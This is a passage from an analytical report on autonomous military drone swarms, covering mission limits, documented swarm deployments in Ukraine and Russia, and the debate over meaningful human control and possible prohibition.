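The simulator modelled a perfect radio network, but outdoors each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues calculate a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) that at least one of five consecutive messages will arrive. This holds only if the losses are independent, which they rarely are. The calculation also counts a warning as successful even if it arrives at the moment of impact, too late to brake. In the second series of flights, the slowest message took almost 2.8 seconds. That leaves at most 1.2 seconds of the four-second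 forecast, when two drones approaching head-on at 10 metres per second each would be at most 24 metres apart.

Radio links will probably limit the size of such a swarm before computing power does. The researchers estimate that the drones' small onboard computers could check almost 4,000 neighbours, but that the radio network would become overloaded long before that.

This monitor protects the drones only from colliding with one another. It cannot detect a power line or a drone from another swarm, because neither sends a box. It also does not check whether a drone is doing the right task, so a drone searching the wrong village passes every check if it keeps a safe distance from its neighbours.

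### Limits fixed in advance

Tests and monitors leave gaps, so commanders can also restrict what the swarm may do. Verbruggen lists several ways to keep human control, including limits on the weapon's modes, area and period of operation. The 2023 US directive likewise requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. The table lists other common limits.

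| Limit | What it contains | What it does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A drone that drifts away or follows a target too far | Any mistake inside the area, or a drone with a false position |
| Duration | A fault that would otherwise continue, or an attack based on old information | Harm done before the time runs out |
| Target type | Attacks on objects that the software assigns to other types | A civilian vehicle that the software takes for a permitted target |
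| Number of attacks | The total damage from a repeated mistake | A wrong choice of target for the attacks allowed |
| Rule for lost contact | Further attacks while nobody can intervene, if the rule forbids them | Mistakes made while the link works |

None of these limits prevents misidentification inside the permitted area. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian lorries, software that recognises 90% of the armoured vehicles but mistakes 2% of the lorries for them will mark, on average, nine armoured vehicles and four lorries. Without a limit on attacks, the swarm may strike all thirteen. Limiting it to five attacks, on marked vehicles chosen at random, would reduce the average number of lorries hit from four to about 1.5, but almost a third of the attacks would still hit lorries. To reduce that share, the commander needs better recognition, a person who checks each target or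 an area without lorries.

Limits are also harder to enforce in a swarm than in a single weapon. If a swarm is allowed to attack at most five targets, its drones have to keep a common count. If the swarm splits into two groups that cannot communicate, each group could make five attacks, for a total of ten. Designers can prevent this by assigning, before launch, one attack to each of five drones. The total then cannot exceed five, but the swarm loses an attack whenever one of those drones crashes before attacking.

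An area limit depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If an opponent sends false satellite signals, the drone can cross the boundary while its software still shows it inside. A time limit is more dependable because it needs only a clock, but 20 minutes is long enough for a column of refugees to enter the area.

Tight limits make testing easier. Engineers who know that a swarm will fly for 20 minutes over open sea don't have to test how it behaves in a city at night.

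### Whose intentions do the settings carry?

Either the commander of the mission or a designer who worked on the weapon years earlier can choose these limits. *Army of None* illustrates the difference with two American air-defence systems. Neither is a swarm, but both can fire without a person approving each shot.

Aegis controls the weapons of more than eighty US Navy warships. Its crews write rules called doctrine statements, which set how much of an attack the computer carries out against each kind of threat. There are four settings:

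- Under Manual, people carry out each engagement themselves.
- Under Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the attack, and a person decides whether to fire.
- Under Auto SM, the computer prepares more of it, but a person still has to act before a missile leaves.
- Under Auto-Special, the computer fires at any threat that fits the rules unless a person stops it.

A captain can combine these modes, for example by using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which leave less time to react. The ship's officers and senior sailors begin drafting the rules months before a deployment, based on the threats they expect, and the captain approves them. Only the captain may activate the rules or delegate that power in writing.

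When the ship arrives in its area of operations, the crew tests the rules against the real traffic there. A key-operated switch cuts the power needed to launch a missile, so the crew can see what the weapon would have fired at under those rules without any risk of firing.

Patriot crews in 2003 could choose from only a handful of modes. Designers had written the rules for each mode years before, and the operators might not fully understand the reasons behind them. In Scharre's account, Patriot's settings reflected the intent of its designers and testers, while Aegis settings reflect the captain's intent.

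Scharre notes that Aegis went almost thirty years without another accident like the one in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The settings are only one possible reason. The Aegis captain he interviewed had eighteen years of experience when he took command of a ship, whereas a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown of a friendly aircraft. Aegis crews also use their system every day at sea. The captain said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, so the good record comes largely from ships under manual control and is little evidence of how safe Auto-Special is.

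A commander's intent can be mistaken too. The crew of the *Vincennes* took an airliner for a fighter, and the captain gave the order to fire. The airliner was on its normal route and sending a civilian identification signal, so Scharre thinks an automatic system with well-written rules would not have fired.

Most swarm playbooks resemble Patriot because, as Verbruggen warns, they too reflect their designers' intentions. Aegis-style rules would give commanders more influence but require more testing, since ten rules that a commander can switch on or off allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A swarm also has no single key, so every drone needs its own cut-out, which nobody can reach by hand once the drone is in the air. Aegis crews have months to prepare and test their rules, while a unit given a new swarm mission may have only hours.

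## What operators decide in the swarm weapons now in use

Armed forces already use small groups of drones whose software makes some of the decisions in an attack. In the better-documented cases, a person still chooses the area and the target, while the drones work out their routes and when each strikes. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell these systems and the soldiers who use them, so the table also gives its quality. The table includes one attack by a single drone, in Zaporizhzhia, because software chose the exact aim point.

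| Case | Who chose the area | Who chose the target | Who chose the moment of attack | What the drones settled among themselves | Number of drones | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Weak: a brief mention in a press survey |
| Swarmer, Ukraine, since 2024 | Operator | Operator, according to the company | Drones, after the operator's order to attack | Which drone attacks, and when | Usually 3, up to 8 in combat, 25 in tests | Fairly good for use in combat, weaker for who approves each target |
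| Pasika, Ukraine | People, in advance | Operator | Operator | Not reported, though they communicate by radio | Not reported | Moderate: a press description and one soldier's account |
| V2U, Russia, since 2025 | Not reported | Software, within an order of priority | Software | Whether the next drone takes over a missed target | Not reported | Moderate for the design, weak for individual attacks |
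| Auterion test in Florida, January 2026 | People | Operator | Operator authorised the attack | Formation and keeping out of one another's way | 3 | Good, but a test |
| Auterion demonstration in Maryland, 2026 | People | Operator, down to the aim point for each drone | Operator | Little beyond flying in formation | 5 | Good, but a demonstration |
| Claimed Ukrainian test near Bakhmut | People | Software, according to a drone maker | Software | No coordination reported | 10 | Weak: one maker's claim |
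| Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People | People chose the petrol station, software the aim point | Software | Nothing | 1 | Moderate: analysis of the drone |

The earliest case is also the least documented. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a survey The Straits Times reprinted from The Economist in 2026, Israel used the first combat drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets, but it is unclear how the drones communicated. Without that information, nobody can tell whether they were a swarm or several drones flown at the same time by separate pilots. It is also unclear whether the drones attacked anything themselves.

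### Small groups under one operator

The best-documented swarms in combat use software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine. In a typical mission, one operator directs a scout drone and two bombers. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which Serhii Kupriienko, then Swarmer's chief executive, said that the operator marks a search area and commands the drones to attack once the target has been located. He said the scout identifies the target and plots a route, and the bombers determine exactly when to release their weapons. The Decoder, describing the same report, adds that the drones decide which of them attacks.

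This description leaves open when the operator decides. If the operator orders the attack after looking at what the scout has found, a person has judged that particular target. If the operator gives the order beforehand and it takes effect as soon as the scout finds something, the person has approved an area and a kind of target, and software has picked the object.

Swarmer describes the first arrangement. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, says in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) that either human pilots carry out the attack by hand or operators select the targets and the drones then attack by themselves. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* likewise reports the company's assurance that humans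 approve strikes. But all three statements come from Swarmer, which sells the system and is listed on Nasdaq. None comes with mission records showing how often an operator examined a target before the attack, or how long that took.

There is better evidence that the system is in use. Cherevko reports that a Ukrainian officer said his unit had deployed it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight drones together, and the company had tested groups of up to 25. Fink and Westlake give a much larger figure, more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they include all missions that the software "supported" and do not say how many involved drones that coordinated with one another.

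The phrase "one operator" also understates the size of the crew. According to Cherevko, a mission with Swarmer's software needs a planner, a navigator and an operator, whereas a conventional one needed nine people. If those figures refer to the usual three drones, the smaller crew still includes one person per drone. Other units want to cut the crew further. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns a whole raid to a single operator because it is short of people.

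Pasika, made by Sine Engineering in Lviv, Ukraine, leaves more of the attack to the operator. The drones navigate on their own to a preselected area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until ordered to strike targets the operator has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults. The survey does not say how many drones one person directs or what the drones decide among themselves by radio, so it is hard to judge how far they act as a swarm.

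Supply flights divide the work in a similar way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that already delivers cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. In the last minutes of the flight, the operator takes manual control, switching from one drone to the next with a click. In Sycara and Lewis's terms, the operator's task is O(1) for most of the flight and O(n) at the end. If each of five drones needs three minutes of manual control, the operator is busy for 15 minutes, and the drones have to arrive one after another or wait their turn.

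### Russia's V2U

After launch, people have less control over the V2U, a Russian attack drone, than over either Ukrainian system. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that it can select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered drones found a small computer that can run software for this. Versions recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator was controlling them.

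Recovered hardware is fairly good evidence of what a drone can do, but it does not show what instructions people loaded before launch, so it is poor evidence of what happened in a particular attack. The Straits Times describes an order of priority in which one drone attacks the most important target, the next drone the second most important, and so on. Somebody has to define "important", but neither account specifies who does this, or whether the list contains particular objects or only types of object.

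The drones coordinate by watching one another. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it takes over that target. If it loses sight of the one ahead, it may go before its turn, and its followers will go with it. In the versions without a radio link, no operator can correct the sequence.

Kateryna Bondar, a military analyst, concluded in April 2026 that the Russian army had "probably" already used a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat, according to blue News. Her wording fits the evidence on the V2U, since there is strong evidence of what it can do but little about individual attacks.

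### Auterion's demonstrations

Auterion, an American company that makes software for drones, has shown its swarms to outsiders, so it is easier to tell which decisions the operator makes and which the drones make. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, describes how the agency's journalist watched five small drones attack a tank on a farm in Maryland. The operator selected five points on the tank in the picture from the lead drone's camera and pressed a single button. The drones then steered themselves, each towards its own point, and hit the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. RTVI's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary, gives the same account.

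The operator therefore chose the tank, the place where each drone would hit it and the moment the attack began. The drones would have followed the tank if it had moved, but they did not choose the target.

In an earlier test with live explosives, Auterion (2026) had one operator send three drones against three targets at a military range in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. Software handled navigation, formation and the final approach, and kept the drones out of one another's way. The company called the test a global first. The targets were inflatable tanks, so the software did not have to distinguish a military vehicle from a civilian one. A successful test of three drones is also too small to usefully estimate how often the system fails.

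Auterion's drones operate one at a time in Ukraine, according to Bloomberg, although The Straits Times had earlier suggested that the company's swarm software might already be in use there. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones with its technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helps to identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he was unable to comment on this.

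According to Meier, a human commander always checks a target that the software has found before a drone may strike it. He also says the technology could already carry out the whole process without a person. If so, the check depends on the rules of the force that uses the weapon, and that force could remove the check without waiting for better drones. Meier told Bloomberg that he wants his company to be able to supply technology that works without a person on request and regards its use as a political decision.

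### The claim about ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had found and killed Russian soldiers without any human involvement after flying to the front and switching to autonomous control. Ars Technica covered the story the same month. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, who described the test at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of the New Scientist report, gives his account.

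By his account, ten drones received orders to search one part of the front and destroy everything their recognition software detected there. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones that flew over the area afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. People thus chose the search area and launch time but left the choice of targets to the software.

There is no recording of the attack. The later flight could show that soldiers had died, but in a heavily contested area it could not by itself show that these ten drones had killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to do so. It adds that such claims are hard to check because drones that fly without a link may leave no operator's log or video.

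Even the date of the test is uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts it around mid-2024. Glavcom also says it took place two years ago, but during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. McAuliffe raises the more serious doubt that the drones may not have selected their targets independently, since they were preprogrammed according to some reports.

Many later accounts left out these reservations. *Ukraine*, a Swiss news article by Toggweiler, states the deaths as fact in its headline, and so does Glavcom. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says that a swarm of ten machines killed at least two combatants, but offers no evidence beyond the press reports. All these accounts trace back to Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and has an interest in their reputation, so the number of accounts does not make the claim more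 certain.

It is also doubtful whether the ten drones formed a swarm. None of the accounts describes them dividing up the area, exchanging information or taking over one another's targets. If each drone searched the same fields and attacked whatever it recognised, without coordinating with the others, they were separate autonomous weapons launched together.

Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had not used the technology on a large scale because its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He added that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a military officer, told New Scientist that his own unit always keeps an operator in control. This supports Kokhanovskyy's account of the rule, but Polozhukhno had no part in the test and cannot confirm or refute it.

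The claim is technically plausible but unconfirmed. There is other evidence that Ukraine has used weapons that select their own targets. According to McAuliffe, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without a radio link to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said the drone was not in mass production. Fedorov is a senior official, but he too was describing his own side's success, and nothing in his statement suggests that the drones operated as a swarm.

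### A machine-chosen aim point in Zaporizhzhia

Selecting a target can itself involve separate decisions about which site to strike and where to aim. In July 2026, a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. According to McAuliffe, people selected the station and software on board the drone chose the final aim point. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks there and that forensic analysis found no link to an operator.

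The operator in Maryland chose the aim points on a live picture, but nobody had such a picture in Zaporizhzhia, so nobody could call off the attack on seeing people near the tanks. The software's choice of aim point may not have caused the deaths, though. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, so it may never have reached its aim point. The strike also involved a single drone, so it is not evidence about how drones decide as a group.

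People can also set limits by drawing the map a drone relies on. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that picked its own target but relied on such a map. Saying only that "a human chose the target" or "the machine chose the target" would misdescribe both cases.

### What already goes wrong in small groups

The clearest published example of a human check that worked is from Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to develop drone swarms. In a trial in June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. InternetUA reports that some of them proposed attacking white civilian pickups parked outside the permitted area, and the human commanders rejected the proposals. A Pentagon official suspected that the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it had learned to recognise white pickups of another make in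 the desert.

The software had got both the type of vehicle and the area wrong, so the person's approval was the last safeguard. The report does not say how many proposals the commanders examined or whether they let any other mistakes through. They also made their decisions in a trial, without the danger and exhaustion of combat.

The official described the commanders as "over the loop", between being in the loop and out of it, because the drones could find and attack a target autonomously while a person confirmed the choice. It is unclear from this description whether the drones had to wait for confirmation or could attack unless somebody objected in time. If they could attack without confirmation, a commander who noticed a white pickup too late could not have stopped the attack on it.

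Radio links cause trouble even with a handful of drones. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. A Swarm Forge participant from another company told Bloomberg that the radio connections were hard to get right, and the Pentagon official added that it was difficult to fit enough computing power for AI on the drones.

Better software cannot make up for poor information. Fink and Westlake warn that there may be little chance to correct weak intelligence once drones are in contested airspace and the links begin to fail. A perfectly coordinated swarm can then attack the wrong place more efficiently. Their warning deserves some weight because they sell such systems.

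### From three drones to hundreds

Past forecasts about swarms have sometimes been too cautious. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cites a forecast in a 2007 study that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. The commentary says 100 are possible today, and the OFFSET exercises support that figure under test conditions.

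RUSI finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in combat in Ukraine and prefers to call the current technology "single operator, multi-platform". In May 2026 the director of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre told the news agency AFP that drone swarms were in the test phase. But analysts cited by Straight Arrow News call Swarmer's missions the first known routine use of swarming in combat. These judgements can all be true if a few units regularly use groups of three while most of the army does not. Bates and Quick found no true swarm anywhere in 2025, but they applied a stricter definition.

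McAuliffe considers it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within a few years, though they need not belong to one swarm. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times expect mature swarms of only tens of drones to take another two or three years.

The size of a drone attack does not show how many drones can work together as a swarm. Russia sends hundreds of drones at a time, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) finds no public evidence that they reassign targets or reorganise an attack together. Ukraine used 117 drones against Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, and the coordination came from eighteen months of human planning. Militarnyi sees real swarm behaviour in Swarmer's small groups, but considers even 25 drones far short of a swarm of hundreds.

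One obstacle to larger swarms is the network. If every drone exchanged data directly with every other, 3 drones would need 3 links, 25 would need 300, and 300 would need 44,850. Engineers can avoid most of these links by connecting each drone only to its neighbours, but information then spreads more slowly, as it does behind a leader robot. According to The Straits Times, analysts expect larger swarms to take years mainly because such networks are hard to enlarge.

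Checking targets one by one is also hard to scale, because the work grows in proportion to the number of targets. At ten seconds each, one operator would need 50 minutes to check 300 targets. An army that wants hundreds of drones to strike together would have to employ many more people to check targets, let one person approve whole groups at a glance, or leave the choice to the software.

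## What meaningful human control requires of a swarm weapon

An operator who approves 300 targets at a glance has taken part in every attack but may not have controlled any of them. The standard usually called *meaningful human control* requires people to understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be responsible for the result. Nobody has settled how much is enough, and governments disagree even about whether to use the term.

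### Where the standard comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British disarmament organisation named after a treaty rule on reviewing new weapons. A background paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes (Article 36, 2016), starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

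The paper then lists four elements of control:

- **Technology.** The weapon is predictable and reliable, and its users can understand how it works.
- **Information.** The people planning an attack know what they want to achieve, what the weapon will treat as a target, and what is in the area, including civilians.
- **Judgement and intervention.** A person decides on the basis of current information, and can step in if the weapon operates for a long time.
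- **Accountability.** This covers the commander, but also the people who build and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

Article 36 sets no minimum standard for any of these elements and describes "meaningful human control" as a way to structure a debate. The elements can therefore show that one swarm is under less control than another, but not where control stops being meaningful.

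In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is generally under less control, because its commander knows less about what it will encounter. If one civilian vehicle enters an area every 30 seconds, a two-minute attack may encounter four vehicles that were not there when the commander approved it, and an hour-long attack may encounter 120. The surroundings also matter, since a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small part of a town.

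In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the theory that the debate lacked. They started from an account of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They derived two conditions by extending this account to actions that people carry out through machines.

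The first condition, *tracking*, requires the weapon's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Their example of a failure is image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had only learned to detect snow in the background. It gave the right answer for most pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Such software fails the condition even before it makes a mistake, because tracking depends on what it would do in different circumstances. The drones that proposed attacking white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial may have had a similar fault, if they responded to a vehicle's appearance and not to whether it was military.

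The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person has to meet both requirements, so the condition fails if the programmers know the weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commander, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

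An attack can be under meaningful human control and still be unlawful. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can have meaningful control, and is guilty because of that control.

### What is different about a swarm

A swarm can fail the tracking condition even if each of its drones meets it. For example, a commander may accept an attack only if it endangers no more than two civilians. Five drones select five vehicles in the same street, and each detects two civilians near its own target. Each drone is within the limit, but together they may endanger ten people. If all five have detected the same two people, the attack is within the limit. The drones can distinguish these cases only by comparing what they have detected, which requires a working radio network.

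Tracking also depends on the link to the operator, because the commander's reasons can change after launch. If a ceasefire begins or a hospital moves into the area, a swarm out of contact can respond only if someone foresaw the change and wrote a rule for it.

Tracing is difficult because knowledge about a swarm is usually spread among several people. One engineer may know the recognition software, another the coordination rules, and the operator the area. Even someone who knew all of this might not predict what the swarm will do. A commander could rely on test results instead, but would need to know which conditions the tests left out.

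The element of timely intervention is harder to meet as well, because a stop order may reach only some of the drones.

### Thirty targets in two minutes

Suppose a swarm proposes 30 targets that will disperse in 120 seconds. An operator needs 20 seconds per target to check what it is, look for civilians nearby and decide whether the attack is worth the expected harm. One operator can therefore judge 120/20 = 6 targets before they disperse. Judging all 30 takes 30 × 20 = 600 seconds of operator time, so the force that owns the swarm has to give something up.

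| Choice | Targets judged one by one | Time needed | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operators | 30 of 30 | 120 s | Five trained people with good pictures, and no time to spare |
| Fewer attacks | 6 of 6 | 120 s | The other 24 targets escape |
| More time | 30 of 30 | 600 s | Targets may move away, and early judgements go out of date |
| Approval in five groups of six | 0 of 30 | 100 s, at 20 s per group | Nobody judges the individual targets |

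Five operators have exactly enough time to judge every target, with no margin. If one target takes 40 seconds, another goes unjudged. The judgements can also be out of date by the time of the strike. If all the drones strike together at the end, each operator's first judgement is 100 seconds old, and a lorry travelling at 36 kilometres per hour has moved one kilometre since then. With a single operator and ten minutes, the first judgement is 580 seconds old. Each drone could instead attack as soon as the operator approves its target, but this gives up the simultaneous strike, which is one of the main military reasons for using a swarm.

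The operator could also divide the two minutes equally and spend four seconds on each of 30 targets. Assuming a judgement takes 20 seconds, the operator would then approve all 30 without judging any of them. This is close to Article 36's example of someone who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indication.

Group approval more accurately reflects what the operator is deciding. The display might show "six armoured vehicles, northern road" above a single button. The operator can judge the location, the type of target and the number of attacks. But no person has checked whether the third vehicle is really armoured, whether an ambulance has stopped beside the fourth or whether the crew of the fifth is surrendering, and the software may not check these things either.

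Checking only a sample of the targets can easily miss errors. If three of the 30 proposed targets are wrong and the operator spends the two minutes checking six at random, the chance of missing all three is 24/30 × 23/29 × 22/28, or about 50%. If the operator approves everything when the sample looks fine, the swarm will attack all three wrong targets about half the time. Sorting the doubtful cases to the top of the list would improve the odds if the software's confidence scores are accurate.

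One judgement can sometimes properly cover a whole group of targets. Article 36 accepts that a single attack, in the legal sense, may involve several strikes on several objects. Thirty military vehicles in a closed column on a desert road, all visible in one picture, share the same surroundings and military importance, whereas thirty scattered through a town do not. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, already forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. Designers could therefore let operators approve a group only when the relevant facts are the same for every target, and require separate decisions otherwise.

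### The case for judging every attack

Human Rights Watch (2016) takes meaningful human control to mean control over selecting and engaging targets, which diplomats call a weapon's critical functions. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

Their best argument comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Those who plan or decide on an attack have to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions, which include cancelling the attack if the facts change. Article 36 argues that these duties fall on people and apply to each attack separately, because a target's military value changes with circumstances. Destroying a bridge may be justified while a tank column is approaching it, but not an hour later. On this view, letting a machine go from one attack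 to the next without a new human judgement violates the structure of the law even if the machine never hits the wrong object, so better recognition software would not solve the problem.

Individual approval has also prevented mistakes in practice, as when the commanders in the Swarm Forge trial rejected the white pickups.

Critics can reply that a person's approval may be no more accurate than the software's proposal. Operators get tired and frightened, and tend to accept what a machine recommends. A human captain ordered the *Vincennes* to fire on an airliner. Software may also improve on human judgement. In the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha argues that AI can help the army validate targets and reduce uncertainty when returning fire at enemy artillery. Returning fire is a narrower task than choosing targets for a swarm, and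 her claim covers only systems that people use properly.

Approval reduces the error rate only if operators reject a larger share of the wrong targets than of the right ones. If 27 of the same 30 targets are right and three are wrong, 10% of unchecked attacks would hit the wrong target. An operator who rejects two of the wrong targets and three of the right ones leaves 25 attacks, one of them wrong, or 4%. A hurried operator who rejects every tenth target regardless leaves 27 attacks, and on average 10% of them are still wrong. Operators who see the same blurred picture that misled the software may be no more likely to reject a wrong target than a right one. A force could test this by planting false targets in exercises.

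This objection refutes the claim that an approval step protects civilians by itself, but not the legal argument, which does not depend on people being more accurate. Still, anyone who accepts Article 36's second premise cannot count a hurried click as the judgement that the law requires. Requiring people to judge every attack therefore means providing enough time, information and operators, and making fewer attacks where these are lacking.

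### Control across the whole operation

One person rarely makes a military decision alone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a chain in which analysts gather intelligence, specialists called targeteers nominate targets, and commanders choose from the resulting list. Each decision narrows the next person's choices. By the time a swarm takes off, people have set its objectives, selected the weapon and decided the conditions for using it. The swarm then works out the local movements, which armed forces call tactical control.

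Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also point out that people can influence a swarm through the orders they give, the software that distributes tasks among the robots, and the method the robots use to coordinate. Looking only at the final click misses most of this human influence.

The legal scholar Mark Roorda went further, arguing that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control even if nobody takes part in the final attack. His argument is most convincing for a case such as a 20-minute mission over open sea, against one type of warship, after patrols have found no civilian vessels. A commander who personally sets those limits, as the captain of an Aegis ship does, may have more control over what happens than an operator who clicks through 30 pictures in two minutes. A January 2026 article from the US Army War College similarly calls for unambiguous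 criteria for the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Planning cannot account for what nobody knew at the time. Article 36 also fears that as weapons become able to act alone for longer, armed forces will stretch the meaning of "an attack" to match. One approval would then cover what used to need thirty legal judgements, and commanders could find a large operation acceptable on balance even though some of the strikes within it were unlawful.

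Verbruggen adds a problem that is particularly serious for swarms. A swarm operator with a slow link and simple sensors may be unable to check before the final engagement whether the situation has changed, whereas the crew of an aircraft or a single drone can. And if the swarm devises its own way of carrying out the mission, legal advisers cannot guarantee in advance that its method will be lawful.

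Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between Asaro and Roorda. They agree with Roorda that a person can control an attack from far away and well in advance. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, and cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law where it would be used, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and how well trained its operators are. A procedure can assign all this to a commander without ensuring that the commander can do it. With a swarm, the general would also need to know how the group behaves after losing a third of its drones.

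How far planning can replace a later judgement depends mainly on how much the relevant facts can change before the strike. They may hardly change in 20 minutes over open sea, but in a town they can change before the drones arrive. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not claim that planning is sufficient for swarms, and they say it is an open question how people can command swarms effectively and responsibly after launch.

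### Should some swarms be prohibited?

If neither route gives people enough control over a weapon, the remaining option is to ban it. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), published by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign that Article 36 helped to found, proposes a treaty that would in effect prohibit weapons without meaningful human control and impose positive duties to maintain control. The proposal covers autonomous weapons in general, but swarms with emergent coordination are among the clearest candidates for prohibition.

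In such a swarm, no robot holds a plan that a person could inspect, and tests can cover only a tiny share of the possible situations. According to Verbruggen, some researchers think it may be difficult to control the swarm effectively once it is running, or to abort the mission if it becomes dangerous. Requiring an operator's approval does not solve this, because an operator can approve an order without being able to foresee how the group will carry it out.

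Supporters of a ban also point to scale. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) mentions fears that armed mini-drones in almost unlimited numbers could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". This is a reason to restrict cheap autonomous drones in general, since a thousand of them would be just as lethal without coordination.

However, a ban on emergent swarms would oddly prohibit some swarms with known targets while allowing others that could hit the wrong target. Suppose an operator selects one tank, and the drones' flight paths emerge from simple spacing rules. The ban would cover this swarm, even though its target is known and only its paths are unpredictable. It would allow a centrally led swarm with poor recognition software, which could follow a predictable route and still mistake a school bus for its target.

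Experts also disagree about how unpredictable emergent behaviour is. Some participants at a UN meeting in 2016 called autonomous swarms inherently unpredictable. Others, cited by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, believe people can predict certain simple behaviours, though not the details, and that careful design and modelling can keep a swarm under control. Verbruggen notes that verifying emergent swarms is not fundamentally impossible and that researchers may yet find a way to do it.

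She suggests a more useful distinction, between the swarm's freedom from its operator and each robot's freedom within the swarm. A better-aimed ban based on this distinction would cover swarms in which the choice of target, or the decision to attack it, arises from interactions that nobody can adequately predict or test.

Even this line would be hard to apply to a real weapon such as Russia's V2U, because outsiders can rarely examine the software and mission settings that would show whether people chose its targets.

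### What has changed since 2019

Verbruggen argued in 2019 that the features that make swarms attractive to armed forces also make them hard to control. Decentralised swarms resist jamming better than centrally led ones but are less predictable. Armed forces can field cheap, simple drones in large numbers, but these drones have weaker sensors and radios.

She expected this to cause strategic problems as well as legal ones. An opponent would find a swarm even harder to interpret than its own operator does, and could not tell whether it was armed. If a reconnaissance swarm strayed across a border, the other side might take it for an attack and respond. Drones that crashed with their explosives intact could later kill civilians. She concluded that people need some control over a swarm after launch, because it can do far more things than a shell or a bomb. She also criticised European research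 programmes for funding swarms without always making human control an essential part of the work.

In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli came to the related conclusion that human control has to shift to the swarm as a whole, because an operator cannot direct every robot in a large swarm and would do harm by trying. They found few studies of how to do this, but rejected the idea that coordination between machines always means humans have no control. The UN institute that published their work said in a summary that significant further study was needed before armed forces could use swarms responsibly (UNIDIR, 2020).

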